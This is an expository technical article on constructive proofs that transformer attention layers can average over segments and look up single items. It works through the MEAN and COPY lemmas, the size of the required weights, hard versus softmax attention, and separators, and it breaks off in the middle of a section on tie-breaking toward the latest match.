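# Constructive proofs that transformers can average and look up: how they work, how large the attention weights must be, and what they say about trained models

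## Attention layers and what a constructive proof establishes

A transformer is a neural network that represents a sequence, such as the words of a text, as a list of vectors and updates each vector several times with information from the others. Large language models are transformers. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, and what a layer computes depends on a few matrices, called its weights. Engineers train the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples until the model's predictions improve. Theorists sometimes choose the weights by hand instead, so that the layer performs some algorithm, and prove that it does. This is called a constructive proof. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects the common recipes for these constructions in one manual.

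Attention heads in such proofs mostly either average over some of the positions or copy from a single position. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), for instance, constructs a five-layer transformer that evaluates arithmetic expressions step by step, and every attention head in it either averages or copies.

### The attention formula

A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each distinct token has its own vector, called its embedding. Attention alone does not depend on token order, so the network adds a second vector, the position embedding, for the token's position. The original transformer of 2017 used sines and cosines for this. Theorists choose position embeddings that suit the proof. The lecture-notes chapter *Transformers* (2024) lists i, i/n, 1/i and 1/i² among published choices, where i is the position and n is the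 length of the input. We write xᵢ for the sum of the two embeddings at position i.

An attention layer has a query matrix Q, a key matrix K and a value matrix V, and it computes

qᵢ = Qxᵢ,  kⱼ = Kxⱼ,  vⱼ = Vxⱼ

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

sᵢⱼ is the attention score. The third line is the softmax function, which turns the scores at position i into attention weights αᵢⱼ, which are positive and sum to one. The output cᵢ is a weighted average of the values. Most language models also apply a causal mask, which sets sᵢⱼ to minus infinity whenever j comes after i. Since exp(−∞) counts as zero, cᵢ averages only the values at position i and earlier.

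Real implementations divide each score by the square root of the key dimension, a constant we can fold into Q. They also run several attention heads in parallel, add the result back to xᵢ, and pass each position through a small feed-forward network.

In a three-token example, the first two coordinates of each vector are used for matching, and the third holds a number to retrieve. Q and K copy the first two coordinates, and V copies the third. The query comes from token 3, whose first two coordinates are (1, 0), so q₃ = (1, 0).

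| Token | Vector | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 6) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 6 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0 |

The exponentials add up to 11.107, and dividing each one by that total gives the weights. The output is 0.665 × 6 + 0.090 × 3 + 0.245 × 0, or about 4.26.

If the aim is to look up the 6 at token 1, 4.26 is a poor answer. The standard fix is to multiply Q by a constant λ, the score multiplier. With λ = 5, the scores become 10, 0 and 5, token 1 gets a weight of 0.993, and the output rises to 5.96. With λ = 10, the error falls below 0.0003.

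The matching set is the set of positions the query is meant to attend to, here only token 1. The gap δ is the smallest difference between a matching score and a non-matching score before multiplication, here 2 − 1 = 1. The accuracy ε is the largest acceptable error.

### Why theorists design with hard attention

However large λ is, tokens 2 and 3 keep some weight, because an exponential is always positive. Only the mask produces an exact zero. (On real hardware a small enough exponential rounds to zero, and some proofs use this.) Soft weights are natural for translation, where one word may correspond loosely to several. But in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) point out that they cause trouble in discrete tasks such as integer arithmetic or running a finite automaton, where every answer includes a little of the wrong item and this error must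 be tracked through every later layer.

Hard attention removes the leakage by definition. Unique-hard attention puts all the weight on one top-scoring position, choosing the leftmost or the rightmost if several tie. Average-hard attention shares the weight equally among tied top positions. For the scores 2, 2 and 0, leftmost unique-hard attention gives weights of 1, 0 and 0, average-hard attention gives ½, ½ and 0, and softmax gives 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. Older papers use plain "hard attention" for either kind and "saturated attention" for the average-hard kind.

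Exact zeros in the attention weights also make it easy to bound the number of different vectors a network can produce. Under unique-hard attention, each new vector depends on at most two vectors from the layer below, the one already at that position and the one at the position it attends to. If there are no position embeddings and the alphabet has two letters, the bound in *Transformers* allows at most 8 different vectors after one layer, 80 after two and 6,560 after three, however long the input. Because the number of possible vectors is finite, a formula of logic can describe the whole network. Masked transformers of this type recognise exactly the star-free regular languages, those that regular expressions can define with complement but without the repetition operator. No comparably simple description exists for softmax attention, whose averages take more and more distinct values as the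 input grows.

Results about hard attention do not automatically carry over to real models, which use softmax. As λ grows, softmax weights approach average-hard weights, and because the rest of the network is continuous, its output on any fixed input approaches the hard-attention output. Yang, Chiang and colleagues suspect that many researchers have this limit in mind when they assume the results transfer, but the limit alone gives no rate of convergence. They supply a rate, in which the required λ depends on the gap, the input length and the size of the inputs. Before their work, nobody had shown that softmax transformers can simulate unique-hard ones in general.

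Their simulation needs either a multiplier or position embeddings that grow with length, so *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) still lists as open whether ordinary softmax transformers can do everything that unique-hard ones can. The converse is known to be false, because a softmax transformer can compute PARITY (whether a string contains an even number of a given letter) and no unique-hard transformer can. Since hard and softmax attention differ in what they can compute, a theorem about one needs a further argument before it applies to the other.

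If the query and key matrices Q and K are zero, every score is zero, and softmax and average-hard attention both weight all unmasked positions equally. Attention can therefore compute a plain average exactly with the smallest possible query and key matrices.

### How to measure the size of the weights

A claim that a construction needs "small" or "polynomially large" weights refers to a parameter norm, and papers use several. The simplest is the largest absolute value of any entry in a weight matrix. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral norm is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

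Different measures of a matrix's size can give very different values. An N × N identity matrix has a largest entry of 1, a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of √N. For an N × N matrix of ones, the values are 1, N and N. One lookup recipe in the *Cookbook* gives every position its own coordinate, and its query matrix contains an identity block as wide as the longest permitted input, so whether the matrix's norm grows with that length depends on which norm is used.

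The notation in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* adds to the confusion. The "ℓ∞ norm" of the parameters is the largest entry, but the condition ‖V‖∞ ≤ 1 in the same lemmas works only if ‖V‖∞ means the largest row sum.

There is a deeper problem with quoting the size of Q or of K alone. Written out, a score is

sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ

so it depends on the two matrices only through their product. Multiply Q by 1,000 and divide K by 1,000, and every score, every weight and every output stays the same. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) states the general version: for any invertible matrix P, one may replace Q by PQ and K by (P⁻¹)ᵀK, and P cancels.

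Some features of real architectures restrict the general version but still allow the plain rescaling. Rotary position encoding, common in current language models, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that a scalar commutes with those rotations, while an arbitrary P may not. Query heads that share a key head must also share the scalar.

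The meaningful quantity is therefore the size of the product QᵀK. Splitting the product evenly between Q and K keeps both factors small, with the spectral norm of each equal to the square root of the product's. This split can change the exponent of n in a bound on Q, but the bound stays polynomial because the square root of a polynomial bound is still a polynomial bound.

*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes that the rank of the product cannot exceed the head dimension (the length of the query and key vectors), so one head cannot produce every possible pattern of scores.

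Even the norm of the product means little without a limit on the inputs. If no input vector has length above R, then

|sᵢⱼ| ≤ ‖QᵀK‖ · R²

where the norm is the spectral one. Doubling every input can quadruple the scores with no change to the weights. Yang, Chiang and colleagues make use of this freedom. Several of their constructions come in two versions: one keeps the position embeddings bounded and multiplies the scores by n just before the softmax, and the other leaves the softmax alone and puts n itself into the position embedding, from where the queries pick it up. The parameters stay fixed in both, and the factor of n sits somewhere else.

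The same dependence appears in how sharply attention's output responds to changes in its input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that the output can change arbitrarily fast when the inputs are unbounded. The proof takes one-dimensional inputs and sets xᵢ = 0. All the scores at position i are then zero and attention is uniform, but the derivative of the output with respect to xᵢ grows without limit as the other inputs spread out. Every known upper bound therefore restricts the inputs to a bounded set. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats this as a mild restriction because a real model has only finitely many possible inputs. That is fair for a fixed vocabulary and a fixed maximum length, but the restriction helps less with constructions whose position embeddings grow with n, because the bounded set then grows too.

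The values also need a limit, because the error in an average or a lookup scales with their size. The input bound B is the largest magnitude among the vectors to be averaged or retrieved. A stray attention weight of 0.01 on a vector of that size can shift the output by 0.01 × B. Some papers instead write M and apply the bound to every coordinate of the whole input vector.

### The order of the quantifiers

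Put together, these quantities give the typical theorem its shape:

*For every length n, input bound B, gap δ and accuracy ε, there exist matrices Q, K and V such that, for every input sequence of length n that respects the bound and the gap, the output at each position is within ε of the exact answer.*

The averaging lemma in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, for example, bounds the largest parameter by a polynomial in M, 1/δ, log n and log(1/ε). It also requires matching scores to be almost equal, since otherwise softmax would give some members of the matching set more weight than others. The lemma does not cover an empty matching set, though a real attention layer would still output something in that case because its weights have to sum to one.

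A statement of this form fixes n and ε first, then the matrices, then the input sequence. The matrices can depend on n and ε but not on the sequence, so a single layer must handle every permitted sequence. A longer input or a stricter accuracy may require different matrices, and in the averaging lemma it does, because the multiplier contains the logarithm of n/ε.

Reversing the order gives the much stronger claim that there exist matrices with which the layer works for every n. Yang, Chiang and colleagues call such constructions parameter-uniform and require their own to be so. The same reversal isn't possible for the accuracy ε. A softmax lookup with finite scores always gives some attention to other positions, so no single setting of the weights achieves every ε.

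Between the two extremes, the *Cookbook* lets position embeddings and numerical precision depend on n. It also lets the parameters depend on a maximum length N, provided that theorists state how the number of parameters scales with N and that the same transformer works on all shorter inputs. It also considers how hard the length-dependent parts are to compute. Without a limit on that difficulty, a theorist could put the answer to an undecidable question about n, such as whether the nth computer program ever halts, into the weights for each n and then claim to have proved that transformers decide the question.

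Many theorems mix the two orders. The arithmetic transformer in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* has five layers, five heads per layer and a vector size that doesn't depend on n, but its parameter values may grow polynomially with n. The same architecture therefore works for every length, but the weights may have to change with n.

### Existence, size and training

A constructive proof shows that some setting of the weights computes a function, which is a result about expressivity. If the proof tracks the weights' norms, it also gives a size that is sufficient. Showing that smaller weights would fail requires a separate proof of a lower bound. A constructive proof also doesn't show whether training would find such weights, which is a question of learnability. An impossibility proof does have a consequence for training, because if no weights of a certain kind compute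 a function, training cannot find any that do, provided the trained model satisfies the proof's assumptions.

A function that a transformer can express may still be hard to learn, as PARITY shows. A softmax transformer for PARITY exists, yet Lin and Barcelo report that training transformers to compute it with high accuracy seems extremely difficult. They cite its sensitivity as the explanation, since changing any single letter of the string changes the answer. Transformers readily learn to decide whether a string has more a's than b's, a task that is far less sensitive because changing one letter rarely changes the answer.

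A model that has learned a function also need not resemble the construction on paper. Its Q and K could differ from the construction's in every entry and still give identical scores, because an invertible change of basis can alter both matrices without changing QᵀK. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, when the matrices have full rank and the heads are distinct, two settings of a grouped-query attention layer compute the same function on all inputs only if they are related by invertible changes of basis of this sort. A comparison of a trained head with a constructed one should therefore use the products QᵀK. Even those may differ without either head being wrong, since a construction only has to be right on the inputs that its theorem covers, and only to within ε.

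## Computing the mean of each segment

A segment is a run of consecutive tokens, such as a sentence or a line of a calculation. A head with zero query and key matrices averages all the tokens it can attend to. To average only one segment, a head needs higher scores inside the segment than outside. The softmax still gives some weight to tokens outside the segment, and the multiplier λ controls how much.

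### A head built from segment labels

Suppose that the n input tokens form ten segments and that each token's vector already holds a label for its segment. The simplest label is one-hot: ten numbers, with a 1 in the place that belongs to the segment and 0 everywhere else. The rest of the vector holds the data, of magnitude at most B. Choose Q, K and V so that

query at i = λ × (label of i)

key at j = label of j

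value at j = data of j

The inner product of two one-hot labels is 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. Every score is therefore λ inside the segment and 0 outside it, and the gap before multiplication is 1. Leave the causal mask aside for now. If the segment has s tokens, the exponentials add up to s·e^λ + (n − s), and the total weight that leaks to tokens outside is

η = (n − s) / (s·e^λ + n − s) ≤ ((n − s)/s) · e^(−λ)

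The tokens inside the segment all have the same score, so they share the remaining weight equally. The output is a blend of two plain averages:

output = (1 − η) · (mean inside) + η · (mean outside)

It differs from the mean inside by η times the difference between the two means. Two means of magnitude at most B differ by at most 2B, so

error ≤ 2B · ((n − s)/s) · e^(−λ)

To keep the error below ε, it is enough to set

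λ = ln( 2B(n − s) / (sε) )

| Input length n | Segment length s | Input bound B | Accuracy ε | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.0001 | 12.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 14.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 7.5 |

The required λ grows only logarithmically with B, 1/ε, and the ratio of tokens outside the segment to tokens inside it. Making B ten times larger or ε ten times smaller therefore adds about 2.3 to λ. Sequence length matters only through the ratio, so a million tokens split into ten equal segments need no larger λ than a thousand tokens split the same way.

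This bound is nearly tight. If every value in the segment is B and every value outside it is −B, the error is exactly 2Bη. Solving for λ without the final inequality lowers the value in the first row of the table from 7.496 to 7.491.

### Fewer label dimensions, larger weights

One-hot labels are wasteful because each segment needs its own coordinate in every key, so a thousand segments would take up a thousand coordinates. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The attention heads it produces accept only one-hot categorical inputs. One of its example programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The compiled model uses 14 coordinates per token, 12 of them for the input embeddings.

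Labels can be shorter if they are allowed to overlap. For example, ten labels spaced equally around a circle of radius 1 need only two coordinates each. Each label's inner product with itself is 1, and its inner product with a neighbour is cos 36° ≈ 0.81. The gap between the two falls from 1 to 0.19, so λ has to rise from 7.5 to about 39.

The table compares this with two intermediate arrangements, for n = 1,000, s = 100, B = 1 and ε = 0.01. All labels have length 1, so λ equals the spectral norm of QᵀK.

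| Ten labels placed | Key dimension | Gap δ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-hot | 10 | 1 | 7.5 |
| at both ends of five perpendicular axes | 5 | 1 | 7.5 |
| as far apart as possible on a sphere | 3 | 0.60 | 12.6 |
| evenly on a circle | 2 | 0.19 | 39 |

Halving the dimension from ten to five doesn't require a larger λ, because opposite ends of an axis have an inner product of −1, which is even lower than 0. The last step, from three dimensions to two, triples λ. The figure of 39 is somewhat pessimistic, because it is calculated as if all 900 outside tokens scored as high as the neighbours do. Only tokens in the two adjacent segments score that high, and if the ten segments are equally long, a λ of about 31 is enough.

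With G labels on the circle, the gap is 1 − cos(2π/G), or roughly 20/G², so λ grows with the square of the number of segments. For a hundred segments of a hundred tokens each, λ must be 9.9 with one-hot labels and about 5,000 with labels on the circle.

*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) faces the same limit, but with positions instead of segments. It encodes positions as multiples of an irrational angle, so no two share a point on the circle. The gap is positive at every length, but it shrinks as more positions are added to the circle. The paper therefore extends its result from average-hard attention to softmax only for inputs up to a certain length.

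### The MEAN lemma

In the construction so far, matching scores are exactly equal. If an earlier layer computes the labels, however, they will contain small errors, so the matching scores will differ slightly. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* covers this case with a lemma about an operation it calls MEAN, and a companion lemma covers copying a single item.

The inputs are vectors x₁, …, xₙ of dimension d + 2 whose coordinates all lie between −M and M, and the last coordinate is always 1. Q, K and V are given matrices. The absolute values in each row of V add up to at most 1, so the values, like the inputs, have no coordinate larger than M. For two positive numbers ρ and δ, the matching set of position i is

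Sᵢ = { j ≤ i : |qᵢ · kⱼ| ≤ ρ }

and the target uᵢ is the mean of vⱼ over Sᵢ. The gap assumption is that for every pair of positions, either |qᵢ · kⱼ| ≤ ρ or qᵢ · kⱼ ≤ −δ. Matching scores are thus close to zero, all others are clearly negative, and none lie in between. One-hot labels satisfy this with ρ = 0 and δ = 1 once the head subtracts 1 from every score. The constant coordinate makes the subtraction possible, and the softmax is indifferent to it.

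The lemma reads:

*Let 0 < ε ≤ M and ρ ≤ δε / (16M ln(4Mn/ε)). Then one causal attention head, with embedding size of order d, produces an output within ε of uᵢ in every coordinate, at every position i whose matching set is not empty. Its largest parameter is at most polynomial in M, 1/δ, log n and log(1/ε).*

The head uses the given keys and values and multiplies the queries by

λ = (1/δ) · ln(4Mn/ε)

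This choice has two consequences that carry the proof: e^(−λδ) equals ε/(4Mn), and λρ is at most ε/(16M), which is at most 1/16.

Take the leakage first. At least one token matches, and its exponential is at least e^(−λρ). Fewer than n tokens fail to match, and the exponential of each is at most e^(−λδ). The weight outside the matching set is therefore below

n · e^(λρ) · e^(−λδ) = e^(λρ) · ε/(4M) < ε/(3M)

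because e^(1/16) is less than 4/3.

Then there is the unevenness inside the set. Matching scores after multiplication lie between −λρ and λρ, so their exponentials differ by a factor of at most e^(2λρ). Including the effect of leakage, each matching weight differs from the ideal 1/|Sᵢ| by at most

(1/|Sᵢ|) · ( e^(2λρ) − 1 + n·e^(−λ(δ−ρ)) ) ≤ (1/|Sᵢ|) · ( ε/(4M) + ε/(3M) ) < 2ε / (3M|Sᵢ|)

The middle step uses e^x ≤ 1 + 2x for x between 0 and 1. These deviations add up to less than 2ε/(3M) over the matching set. Since no coordinate of a value exceeds M, the total error is at most M · (ε/(3M) + 2ε/(3M)) = ε, which completes the proof.

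The polynomial bound on the parameters is really a bound on λ. The head's query matrix is λQ, so the bound holds for the parameters only if the entries of Q and K are also moderate, as they are in the paper's arithmetic transformer.

For n = 1,000, M = 1, δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the lemma's λ is ln(400,000), or 12.9, compared with 7.5 for the labelled segments. (The lemma formally requires δ < M, but the proof for averages never uses this.) Of the difference of 5.4, 4.6 arises because the lemma must hold even when only one token matches, so its bound cannot include a division by s = 100. Another 0.7 comes from a factor of 2, since the lemma's proof reserves part of the permitted error for unevenness. The last 0.1 comes from counting n tokens outside the segment when there are only n − s.

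### What a larger input bound costs

In the lemma, M is inside a logarithm in λ but in the denominator of the limit on ρ, so raising M changes λ much less than it changes the limit. If M rises from 1 to 10 in the example, λ rises only from 12.9 to 15.2, but the permitted spread of matching scores falls from about 0.00005 to 0.000004, by a factor of nearly 12.

Raising λ suppresses leakage exponentially but makes the weights on matching tokens more uneven. Two matching tokens whose scores differ by 2ρ get weights in the ratio e^(2λρ), or roughly 1 + 2λρ. With values as large as M, this shifts the average by an amount of order Mλρ, so only a smaller ρ can compensate for a larger M.

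Yang and colleagues find the same division in their general simulation of average-hard attention. Let X be the largest entry in the network's input vectors (or 1, if that is larger) and ε′ the error already present when a layer begins. The error after the layer is then at most a constant times

X · ( n·e^(−λδ) + λ·X·ε′ )

The first term is leakage, and a λ of order (1/δ)·log(nX/δ) keeps the final error down to any chosen inverse power of n. The second is inherited error, which λ amplifies. The ties are exact in the ideal network, but inherited error breaks them in the softmax version.

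### Deriving the labels from separators

Real inputs rarely come with segment labels, but they often contain separators, such as full stops, line breaks or equals signs. The arithmetic transformer in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* writes out a calculation as a chain of ever shorter expressions, with an equals sign after each. It numbers the expressions by counting the equals signs.

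To count the separators, a head with zero queries and keys first averages an indicator that is 1 at a separator and 0 elsewhere. Under the causal mask, its output at position i is cᵢ/i, where cᵢ is the number of separators up to and including i. This average is exact and requires no choice of λ. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) defines a small programming language for counting that compiles exactly into softmax attention, whereas its predecessor RASP relies on average-hard attention.

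The feed-forward layer then multiplies cᵢ/i by i, which the position embedding supplies, to get cᵢ. In a later layer, a head compares the counts with three-dimensional queries and keys:

query at i = (1, cᵢ², 2cᵢ)

key at j = (−cⱼ², −1, cⱼ)

score = −(cᵢ − cⱼ)²

The score is 0 within a segment and −1 or lower between segments, because different whole numbers differ by at least 1. The gap is therefore 1 for any number of segments, and the MEAN lemma applies. Three dimensions are enough because the entries can grow with the number of segments, G, and the keys contain numbers as large as G². In the circle arrangement, the labels have length 1, but the gap is of order 1/G². Both arrangements use a fixed number of dimensions, and both require magnitudes that grow quadratically with the number of segments.

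The arithmetic transformer uses this head in its fourth layer. An earlier layer sets a flag at each token where the model could carry out an operation. The head averages the flag over the current expression, and the feed-forward layer multiplies that average by the expression's length so far. The result shows whether the expression contains a flagged token at or before the current one.

A six-token example has one separator, shown as a bar. The last two rows give the scores for a query at position 6, before multiplying by λ.

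| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 4 | 6 | \| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average of indicator | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Count | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score with gate | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a segment with values 1, 2 and 3, the head should output 2. But the separator that opens the segment has the same count as the segment's tokens, so it takes a quarter of the attention weight. If the separator's value is 0 and λ = 7.5, the head outputs 1.50. Adding a gate, an extra key coordinate that lowers every separator's score by 1, brings the output to 2.001. The construction in *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) also needs a gate, because each separator there has the same label as a neighbouring grid cell. Once the gate lowers the separators' scores far enough, they count as non-matching tokens in the leakage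 bound.

### Where the large numbers come from

The attention heads in this scheme need only modest multipliers, but multiplication in the feed-forward layer needs much larger weights. The construction multiplies a and b with four hidden units, using the identity (a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab. It approximates the squares with the network's activation function, GeLU, which is curved near zero. To keep the inputs where the curve is close to a parabola, it divides them by a large constant κ, then multiplies the result by about 0.3κ². The paper's proof requires κ ≥ 10M³/(3ε). With positions up to 1,000 and an error of 0.01, that means an output weight of about 3 × 10²². This estimate is loose because the odd terms in the expansion cancel, and a finer calculation reduces it to about 10¹⁰. Both numbers are polynomial in n and 1/ε, as the theorem requires, but much larger than a λ of 12.9.

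Yang and colleagues avoid this multiplication by using a second attention layer, which turns the average into a count by looking up the position numbered cᵢ. This requires their position embeddings to contain i and i².

Raw positions also affect the lemma, because M bounds every coordinate of the input vector, not only the data. The arithmetic transformer's vectors contain i and i² from the first layer on, so M is at least n². For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this raises the lemma's λ from 12.9 to 26.7 and lowers the permitted ρ to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

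Much of that comes from how the lemma defines M. The proof uses M only to bound the values, so B can replace M throughout, provided ε ≤ B. A head that averages a flag has B = 1, however large the position numbers elsewhere in the vector are, so λ goes back to 12.9 and ρ to 0.00005.

Dividing the positions by n does not remove the growth, because λ must then be n² times larger. The feed-forward layer produces cᵢ/n, so neighbouring labels differ by 1/n and the gap between their squared differences is 1/n². For n = 1,000, λ rises from 12.9 to 12.9 million.

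### Tags in place of counts

If there is only one separator and only the tokens after it matter, a model can average them without counting. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) gives an explicit two-layer construction. Each number x becomes the vector (x, −1), and the separator becomes (0, −T) for some large T. In the first layer, every token after the separator attends to it with a score of T, and so puts nearly all its attention there. The value matrix then copies T into the second coordinate of those tokens as a tag. Earlier tokens cannot see the separator, so their second coordinate ends up at 0. The separator's second coordinate also ends up at 0, because −T and T cancel, so the separator needs no gate. The second layer attends to the tagged tokens and averages their first coordinates.

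They prove that the output tends to the correct mean as T goes to infinity, but give no rate. The construction suggests that T must be large. The first layer compares whole vectors, including the data, so two numbers of size B can give each other a score of B² + 1, and T has to exceed that by a margin that grows with log n. For B = 10, T must be above 101, whereas with separate labels the same B adds only 2.3 to λ. The method also doesn't extend to several segments as it stands, because tokens after a second separator would get the same tag as those after the first.

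### From means to sums

Multiplying a mean by the group size gives the sum. In *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) use the MEAN lemma this way to add k numbers written digit by digit. They divide each number's digits into short blocks, and the position embedding gives each digit's block number. One attention head matches block numbers by −(difference)² and averages the digits in a block, each multiplied by its place value, over all k numbers.

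To find the group's size t, a second head averages a flag that is 1 only at the group's first token, which gives 1/t. Another head then looks up t, and a feed-forward layer multiplies it by the mean. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a language for describing transformer computations. RASP computes the length of the whole input the same way, by dividing 1 by the average of a flag that is 1 only at the first position.

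The digits in one of these groups are scattered across the whole list. The averaging doesn't require matching tokens to be adjacent, so with suitable labels the head averages any group.

### The causal mask and short segments

Under a causal mask, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The head therefore computes a running mean of each segment, and only the segment's last token gets the full mean. In the error bound, s becomes the number of matching tokens so far, and n becomes the current position.

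Leakage is largest at the start of a segment. In the example with ten segments of 100 tokens, λ is 7.5 and e^λ is about 1,800. The first token of the last segment can attend to itself, which is the only matching token, and to 900 others. The leakage is therefore 900/(1,800 + 900), or one third, and the error can be as large as 0.67. This does no harm if later layers use the mean only at the end of each segment. If the mean has to be accurate at every position, λ has to be about 12.1, close to the 12.9 of the MEAN lemma, which makes no assumption about the size of the matching set.

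Exact averages can avoid the problem. Multiplying the running average at position i by i gives the sum of everything so far, and subtracting the corresponding sum from just before the segment gives the segment's total. But this requires the model to look up the earlier average, and multiplying that average by its position magnifies any error in it.

### Empty segments

The MEAN lemma does not cover an empty matching set, and the output in that case can be misleading. In the six-token example, the query from the separator at position 3 has no match, because the tokens before it have a different count and the gate excludes the separator itself. All three visible scores are −1, so the weights are equal and the output is (4 + 6 + 0)/3, or 3.33, even though the segment is still empty. No choice of λ changes this, because multiplying equal scores by λ leaves them equal.

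*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the fallback deliberately. One head uses hard attention to average over a block of positions. When all positions in the block carry a certain marker, the head gives them exactly equal weight and gives every other position zero weight. When none of them carries it, the head attends uniformly to all positions.

More often a designer wants an empty segment to give zero, as it does in RASP. Lindner and colleagues require every compiled program to begin with a special beginning-of-sequence token, which their compiler needs to produce arbitrary attention patterns. This token can serve as a default if it has a value of 0 and a key of ½ in every label coordinate, which makes its score λ/2, halfway between a match and a non-match. Any members of the segment outscore the default token, which outscores all other tokens, so it has the highest score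 only when the segment is empty. Adding the default halves the effective gap between scores, so λ rises to about 23 for n = 1,000, B = 1 and ε = 0.01.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, studies a closely related task. At one trigger token, the model must output the mean of the tokens so far, leaving out the beginning-of-sequence token, and everywhere else it must output zero. Ran-Milo proves that as the worst-case error of a one-layer softmax model goes to zero, its attention to the beginning-of-sequence token must approach 1 at every position except the trigger, with probability close to 1 over the random inputs. If a noticeable share of the attention went to ordinary tokens, the value matrix would have to map those tokens nearly to zero to keep the output at zero, and the trigger could no longer recover their mean. For models with several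 layers, the theorem guarantees this concentration only at some position in at least one layer. Ran-Milo also constructs a layer that solves the task exactly with no attention to the beginning-of-sequence token, by replacing the softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one.

The theorem concerns networks made only of attention layers. A feed-forward layer can also correct a head's output when no position matches, provided the model can detect that case. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, one head outputs the position of the latest equals sign, and this output is meaningless before the first equals sign appears. The exact average cᵢ/i is 0 until then and at least 1/n afterwards, so the feed-forward layer checks this average and replaces the head's output with 0 when the average is 0.

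## Looking up a single item by label, position or recency

If exactly one position matches a query, the average over the matching set is that position's value, so the heads described so far can already retrieve single items. But often several positions match. For example, a long calculation contains many equals signs, and the arithmetic transformer needs the position of the latest one. A lookup head then has to rank the matches as well as suppress everything else, and ranking requires larger attention weights.

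### The COPY lemma

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* includes a lemma about an operation called COPY, which returns the value at the matching position with the highest rank. The rank of position j is a number rⱼ contained in its input vector. The lemma makes the same assumptions as the MEAN lemma, so qᵢ · kⱼ is within ρ of zero for a match and at most −δ otherwise. It also assumes that the ranks of any two positions differ by at least δ.

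The head adds one coordinate to the queries and one to the keys:

query at i = (λqᵢ, μ)

key at j = (kⱼ, rⱼ)

score = λ(qᵢ · kⱼ) + μrⱼ

If ρ ≤ δ²/(8M), the output is within ε of the right value in every coordinate, at every position that has a match, with

λ = 8M ln(2nM/ε) / δ²

μ = 3 ln(2nM/ε) / δ

Let L = ln(2nM/ε). The proof shows that the correct position outscores every competitor by at least L. A lower-ranked match scores at least μδ = 3L less because of its rank. Inexact matching can offset at most 2λρ ≤ 2L of this, which leaves a margin of at least L. A non-match scores at least λ(δ − ρ) ≥ 7ML/δ less because it doesn't match, but a higher rank can offset up to 2Mμ = 6ML/δ. This leaves at least ML/δ, which is at least L because M ≥ δ. Each competitor's exponential is therefore at most e^(−L) = ε/(2nM) times that of the correct position. There are fewer than n competitors, so together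 they receive less than ε/(2M) of the attention weight. Moving that much weight between values of size M changes the output by at most ε.

Ranks run from −M to M, so the rank bonus can favour a non-matching position by as much as 2Mμ. This bonus must never outweigh a mismatch, which is why M multiplies λ here but appears only inside a logarithm in the MEAN lemma.

To find the latest equals sign, the arithmetic transformer sets qᵢ to 1 at every position, kⱼ to 0 at an equals sign and −1 elsewhere, and both the rank and the value to j. Since the vectors contain j, M is at least n. For n = M = 1,000, δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, L is 19.1, which makes λ about 153,000 and μ about 57. The rank bonus can then give a wrong position an advantage of up to 115,000, but a mismatch lowers its score by at least 134,000.

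COPY tolerates inexact matching better than MEAN because a lookup only requires the correct position to score highest, while any unevenness in the scores distorts an average. With these numbers, ρ can be at most about 0.0001 for COPY, compared with 0.00000003 for MEAN.

In the formula for λ, M bounds the ranks outside the logarithm and the values inside it. A head that copies a flag of size 1, with ranks up to 1,000, needs a λ of only 97,600. Likewise, δ² is the product of the gap between scores and the gap between ranks. If we track the two gaps separately, dividing every rank by 1,000 leaves λ unchanged, because the largest rank and the rank gap shrink by the same factor. The lemma as stated uses the smaller gap for both, so the same division would raise λ to 98 million.

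### Choosing the latest match

To imitate rightmost unique-hard attention with softmax, Yang and colleagues add a small tie-breaking term to each score and multiply the sum by a large factor. If matching scores are at least 1 above the others, the new scores are

latest match: 2γn · (sⱼ + j/(2n))

earliest match: 2γn · (sⱼ − j/(2n))

latest match, without n in the bonus: γn² · (sⱼ − 1/j)

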